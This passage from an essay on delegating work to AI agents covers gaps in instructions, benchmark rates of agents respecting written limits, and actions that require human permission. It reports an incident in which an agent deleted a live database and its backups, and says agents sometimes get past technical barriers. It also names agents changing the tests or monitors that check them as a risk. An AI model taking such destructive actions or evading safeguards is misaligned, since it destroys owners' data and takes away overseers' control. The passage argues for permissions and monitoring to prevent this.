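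Delegating to a machine therefore takes more than a well-written intent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include clarity of intent, authority, accountability, clear boundaries and ways to establish trust. Current agents can work with the first four if people supply them. Trust is harder because the issuer has to establish it anew for each model and type of task.

### The remedy for each gap

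For AI agents, the gaps call for somewhat different remedies from Bungay's.

| Gap | Remedy for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Name the exact object and the facts the agent can't find, let it look up the rest, and use a harness that makes asking easy | The agent doesn't know which limits nobody mentioned |
| Alignment | State the result, the reason and what wins in a conflict, and approve a backbrief before expensive work | People approve without reading, and the agent may depart from what it said |
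| Effects | List the conditions for each step, have the harness test them, and allow replanning within the boundaries | Nobody can test a condition that is missing from the list |
| Coordination | Have one person or program assign files and systems to each agent | The agents lose some freedom to adapt |

More detail is the right remedy for specifying the object and the limits. A purpose and a backbrief suit work where the issuer can't foresee every choice, and freedom to replan suits reversible steps. The evidence is strongest for naming the object and weakest for stating the reason.

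Some steps need a limit whatever the intent. Written limits usually work. In *AM-Bench*, agents with complete orders respected them in 98.7 per cent of runs. But if each run had an independent 1.3 per cent chance of a violation, an agent that did a hundred such tasks would have about a 73 per cent chance of breaking a limit at least once. That risk may be acceptable when the result is an untidy file, but not when the agent can destroy the only copy of something.

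An agent should therefore need a person's permission to:

- delete or overwrite anything that nobody can restore;
- change a live system or settings that other programs share;
- publish or send anything outside the organisation;
- spend money beyond a fixed amount;
- obtain new access, or give another agent more authority than it has itself;
- change the tests, logs or monitors that people use to check its work.

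The owner shouldn't rely on the agent to respect these boundaries. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the system when it deleted the live database and its backups. The order didn't restrict the agent to the test copy. Adding that restriction would have helped, but withholding the password to the live database would have been safer. Ji and colleagues also want the operating system to block such commands until somebody confirms them, because this works even when the model misjudges the order. Agents can sometimes get past technical barriers too, as the long-running OpenAI model did, so important systems also need monitoring.
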